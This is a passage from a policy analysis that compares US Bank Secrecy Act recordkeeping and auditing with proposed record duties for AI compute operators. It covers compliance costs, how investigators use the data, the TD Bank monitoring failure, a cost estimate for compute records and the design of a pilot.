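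Unlike a government examiner, an auditor works under a contract with the company, which chooses and pays the auditor. The contract determines what the auditor sees. If the company withholds a file, the auditor can object, criticize the company in its findings or resign, but can't issue a summons. An auditor also can't impose a penalty, and its referral of a case to an agency doesn't carry the authority of an examiner's. The auditor reports its findings to the company unless the contract or a law requires otherwise.

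Private auditors have advantages too. A company may show them things it would hesitate to show the government, such as a model still in training, and they can start work without an act of Congress. They can probably pay engineers more than an agency can. Because the company invites them in, *Patel* poses no problem. The Stored Communications Act is also less of an obstacle, since it lets providers share customer records with private parties, though not the contents of customers' files.

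But the accord doesn't fill the gap in compute records, because the reported commitments concern internal controls and don't appear to require a record of each job. The list includes companies that train on their own chips, where outside checks are rarest, but it omits Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest cloud operators, and all smaller resellers.

The BSA uses both kinds of checking. Money services businesses must arrange independent reviews of their compliance programs. An employee can do the review, provided that person isn't the compliance officer and doesn't report to them. The accord is stricter about who can do the review. One of the first steps government examiners take is to read the past reviews and see whether the business fixed the problems.

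A compute law could do the same with outside auditors. The auditors would test more job records each year than the examiner, who would recheck a few of those records along with some the auditors hadn't chosen. The law would have to give the examiner the auditors' full reports and working papers, and require the auditors to tell the agency if a company dismissed them or limited what they could see.

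## What the records cost and what they have been good for

FinCEN estimates that the main BSA recordkeeping rules cost US businesses about $534 million a year. There seems to be no matching estimate of what the records are worth. Most of the evidence on usefulness concerns the reports that banks send to FinCEN, because FinCEN can count how often investigators search them. Little of it covers the records that stay at the bank.

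### What the bank rules cost

US agencies have to estimate how much paperwork their rules create. FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2024) covers the Travel Rule and the records of transfers, loans, bank accounts and prepaid cards. It puts the work at about 5 million hours a year across 273,832 institutions, and values each hour at $106.30. For the three largest groups affected by the transfer rules, that works out as follows:

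| Institution | Number | Hours a year, each | Cost a year, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 10,062 | 162 | $17,221 |
| Money transmitters | 16,897 | 78 | $8,291 |
| Agents of money services businesses | 229,161 | 5 | $532 |

These figures are much less reliable than they look. FinCEN doesn't know how many transfers each bank handles, so it assumes the same 162 hours for a tiny credit union and for JPMorgan Chase. It kept most of its hourly estimates from the previous renewal because it had no better ones, and when it asked the public for data, it received two comments. The total also leaves out the cost of identifying customers when they open accounts.

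The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, collected 2018 costs from 11 banks and credit unions of very different sizes for *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020). Complying with the whole BSA cost them between about $14,000 and $21 million each. On average, customer checks made up 29 percent of that cost, reports to the government 28 percent, transfer records about 5 percent, and records of money order sales and similar purchases about 1 percent. Eleven institutions can't represent the whole industry. GAO also counted software separately, so the 5 percent leaves out part of the cost of transfer records at banks that automate them.

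Automation greatly reduced the work. One community bank checked about 5,000 transfer records by hand and spent 16 percent of its BSA budget doing so, and another checked about 6,300 and spent 13 percent. Two of the largest banks handled over a million transfers each and spent very little staff time on the records. Automation also saved time on section 314(a) searches, in which banks look for the names of suspects. One small credit union searched its files by hand and needed about eight hours for each list of names, while most of the others needed an hour or less. FinCEN sent out 28 lists that year, so the credit union spent over 200 hours on them.

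Small banks also paid more relative to their size. Complying with all BSA requirements cost the three smallest banks about 2 percent of their operating expenses and the three largest 0.6 percent.

Better figures may come from two newer surveys. In April 2026, the Treasury asked for comments on a proposed voluntary FinCEN survey of compliance costs, which would start with money services businesses, contacted through their trade associations (Orrick, *Treasury requests comment on proposed voluntary survey of BSA/AML compliance costs*, 2026). The FDIC had proposed a similar survey of banks in January (Orrick, *FDIC requests comments on proposed survey of BSA/AML compliance costs*, 2026). Neither agency appears to have published results by December. Banks may struggle to answer. Banterra Bank, a community bank with over $3 billion in assets, told the FDIC that its BSA costs are hard to separate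 because the same employees and software also handle fraud. Compute operators would have the same trouble separating the cost of required records from the cost of logs they already keep for billing.

### How much investigators use the data

GAO also surveyed 5,257 investigators, analysts and prosecutors at six federal agencies, and about 57 percent responded. GAO estimated that 72 percent of those who worked on investigations from 2015 through 2018 had used BSA reports. At least 74 percent of the staff who used the reports said they had no other source for the information or only a less efficient one.

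Use of the reports varied greatly by type of crime. Of the staff who worked on fraud, 89 percent used them, compared with only 14 percent of those who worked on the spread of weapons of mass destruction. GAO thought some staff in the low-use areas might not know the reports well. Still, supporters of compute records count help with building weapons among the main dangers, so the low figure is a reason not to assume that the success with fraud would carry over.

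FinCEN's own figures are larger but harder to interpret. Authorized users searched BSA data more than 63.9 million times in the 2025 fiscal year, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Over 61 million of those searches came from a few federal agencies that have BSA data integrated into their own systems. Many were probably automatic, since the FBI runs monthly searches for its open cases. Of the roughly 1,400 users who answered a satisfaction survey, 92 percent said the data supported an existing investigation or examination. FinCEN warns that low response rates may make the survey less useful.

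IRS criminal investigators come closer to measuring results. The IRS (2026) reports that these investigators searched BSA data in 94 percent of their cases in the 2025 fiscal year, and that almost 89 percent of investigations had a BSA filing on the main suspect. But only 11.7 percent began with a filing, so the filings mostly helped with cases that investigators already had. Investigators would use compute job records in the same way.

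None of these figures measures how often investigators solved a case using a bank's own records. The figures for section 314(a) searches come closest, because banks search records they hold. In fiscal year 2025, FinCEN passed on 1,065 requests about 6,883 subjects, and institutions found 64,259 matches, or about nine for each subject. Use seems to be growing, since ABA Banking Journal's *Terrorism and money laundering aggregates published* (2026) gives a total of only 9,091 requests from late 2002 to June 2026. The matches are encouraging for retrieval because they show that a search can find a suspect's account or transaction, but they don't show that the records mattered to the case.

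GAO's survey also provides some indirect evidence. Among staff who had used BSA reports in prosecutions, an estimated 83 percent said the reports at least occasionally gave them a basis for getting further evidence, such as subpoenaed bank records, that led to more charges. So the reports often seem to direct investigators to the fuller records at the bank. If a compute rule required records but not reports, investigators would lack that direction and depend more on asking every operator.

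### The case against the bank rules, and the reply

Critics say the rules cost too much for what they produce. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) cites a survey that put the cost of anti-money-laundering compliance in the United States and Canada at over $60 billion a year. One small community bank in GAO's study filed two suspicious activity reports in 2018 at nearly $18,000 each. Another bank reviewed about 7,000 alerts, investigated 60 and filed nine reports. Nobody can say what a conviction costs, because investigators use many sources and, as GAO found, agencies can't directly link a report to its effect on a case.

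Critics also argue that the government collects far more than it needs. Banks have good reason to report whenever they are in doubt, since they may face a penalty for missing a suspicious transaction but seldom for reporting an innocent one. Cash reports involve no such judgment, but institutions still filed about 167 million of them in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). Law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4 percent of these through FinCEN's portal during that decade.

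The third objection is privacy. Sponsors of a House bill (U.S. Congress, 2025) complain that FinCEN collects millions of reports a year on the "economic activity of ordinary Americans".

The rules can also lead banks to close customers' accounts. In another survey, GAO found that 40 of 86 banks with money transmitter customers had closed at least one transmitter's account for money-laundering reasons from 2014 through 2016. Some customers hadn't supplied the information the bank needed, and others had become unprofitable because of compliance costs. In the 2020 study, one small community bank had decided against opening a branch near a college because monitoring the many international students would have been too risky and expensive.

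Defenders reply that the rules deter crime and let investigators trace money afterwards, but the evidence for deterrence is thin. One community bank told GAO that most of its suspicious activity reports were about customers splitting cash deposits to stay below the reporting threshold. Those customers evidently knew about the rule and changed how they deposited cash, but they were still using the bank.

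The argument about tracing is stronger. Law enforcement officials told GAO that without a BSA report, an investigator may have to find out which banks a suspect uses and then subpoena each one, which can take weeks or months. A low rate of use doesn't prove that most records are useless, because nobody knows in advance which ones a case will need. Raising the cash reporting threshold in line with inflation, to about $72,880, would have cut the number of reports by at least 90 percent. But in nearly half of the investigations the IRS opened in fiscal year 2025, the main suspect had a cash report for under $20,000.

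Tracing justifies keeping records more than it justifies sending reports, because investigators can ask banks for the few records they need. A bank also has no reason to be overcautious about a record it must keep for every large transfer. The objection that banks refuse some customers still applies, because identity checks are part of the cause.

### What went wrong at TD Bank

Records achieve little if nobody looks at them, as the TD Bank case shows. According to prosecutors, TD's automated system failed to monitor 92 percent of the bank's transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, from January 2018 to April 2024. Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank's accounts. The bank and its parent company pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay over $1.8 billion, according to Traders Union's *FinCEN highlights seven BSA-driven cases in law enforcement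 awards*. FinCEN fined the bank a further $1.3 billion.

TD had data on these payments because it processed them, but it had left whole types of transaction, including domestic clearinghouse payments and most checks, out of its monitoring. The data could help investigators reconstruct the payments later, but did not help stop them at the time.

A compute operator could make the same mistake by running its training classifier on only some clusters. An examiner should therefore ask what share of accelerator-hours the classifier covers, and check what the operator did when the classifier's results didn't match the declared purpose. The law would have to explicitly require operators to follow up on these mismatches. Prosecutors could charge TD partly because the BSA requires banks to run a monitoring program, and a recordkeeping duty alone would not require compute operators to run one.

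### A rough estimate for compute

Records of the largest compute jobs should cost little compared with the jobs themselves. If the record of Tarn's April run took 80 staff hours, it would cost $8,504 at FinCEN's hourly rate, or 0.06 percent of Tarn's $14.4 million bill. Each of the two most expensive suspicious activity reports in GAO's study took that long. Most of the work would be checking Tarn's identity, its declared purpose and its earlier jobs.

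Storage is also cheap. At 2 cents per gigabyte a month, an operator with 100,000 accelerators would pay about $1,000 a month to store 90 days of full telemetry and ten years of random samples.

Small clouds would find the duty harder to meet, as small banks do. The table assumes a small cloud pays for 1,000 hours of staff time a year at FinCEN's rate, plus $14,000 for an outside audit, the average paid by the nine smaller banks in GAO's study. It assumes a large operator spends ten times as much.

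| | Small cloud | Large operator |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 800 | 100,000 |
| Yearly revenue if fully rented at $2 an hour | $14 million | $1.75 billion |
| Yearly cost of the duty | $120,300 | $1.2 million |
| Share of revenue | 0.9 percent | 0.07 percent |

The staffing figures are guesses, but the gap between the two columns would probably remain with better estimates, because even a small cloud provider needs someone who understands the rule. A shared record system or a free standard form would help small providers most.

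Large operators would face higher one-time costs than small ones. When US banks had to start recording beneficial owners in 2018, one very large bank in GAO's study spent about $3.7 million on new systems and on training about 4,000 employees, while a small credit union spent under $100.

Checking what jobs actually do could cost far more than keeping the records. In GAO's study, banks spent about 83 percent of their suspicious-activity budgets on monitoring and investigating alerts, and about 7 percent on completing and filing the reports. Kimpson's current probe might raise 1,000 or more false alarms an hour on 10,000 chips. If each took five minutes to dismiss, the operator would need more than 80 people on duty at all hours. A rule that required this monitoring before the error rates improved would lose the cost advantage of using billing data.

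Even a cheap rule could cost a lot per investigation. A rule covering 100 small clouds and ten large operators would cost about $24 million a year, based on the table's figures. If the records were used in ten investigations a year, that would be about $2.4 million each, not counting government spending on examiners. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how serious the investigations are, which can't be determined from bank data.

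*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) draws partly on money-laundering rules and proposes reviewing compute logs to help enforce a ban on training runs above a set size. The evidence from banks is much stronger for tracing activity after the fact than for this kind of prevention.

### What a pilot should measure

A pilot could replace many of these guesses within a year. It should include a large cloud company, some small clouds, at least one chain of resellers and a company that trains models on its own chips. The firms that volunteer would probably be the best organized, so the agency may need to pay some others to take part.

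The agency should create test jobs whose details it already knows. It could rent accelerators through a reseller, split a training run between two operators, or declare a small training job as deployment. Months later, examiners who don't know the answers would ask the operators to identify who ran each job, when, on how many chips and for what purpose. The main result would be the share of questions answered correctly, reported separately for each kind of job because operators will probably do well on direct rentals, and a good average could hide failures on rentals through resellers.

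Asking more questions gives a more precise estimate of how often operators answer correctly. If they answer 57 of 60 correctly, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 86 to 99 percent. If they answer 285 of 300 correctly, the range narrows to about 92 to 97 percent.

The pilot should also time each answer and count the staff hours it took. An average would conceal the worst delays, so the agency should publish the longest response times too. To measure the cost per record, employees should log their hours on the pilot as they work, which avoids Banterra's problem of separating the costs afterwards. The pilot should report set-up costs separately, because including them would make the first year's records look far more expensive than later ones.

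Two other counts would show the burden on customers: how many honest customers had to explain a false alarm, and how many an operator turned away or lost because of the checks.

The most informative test would compare two teams of investigators working on the same jobs. One team would get the new job records, and the other would get only the invoices, scheduling logs and electricity bills that operators already keep. If the second team did nearly as well, drafters could drop most of the new fields and require operators to retain the records they already keep.
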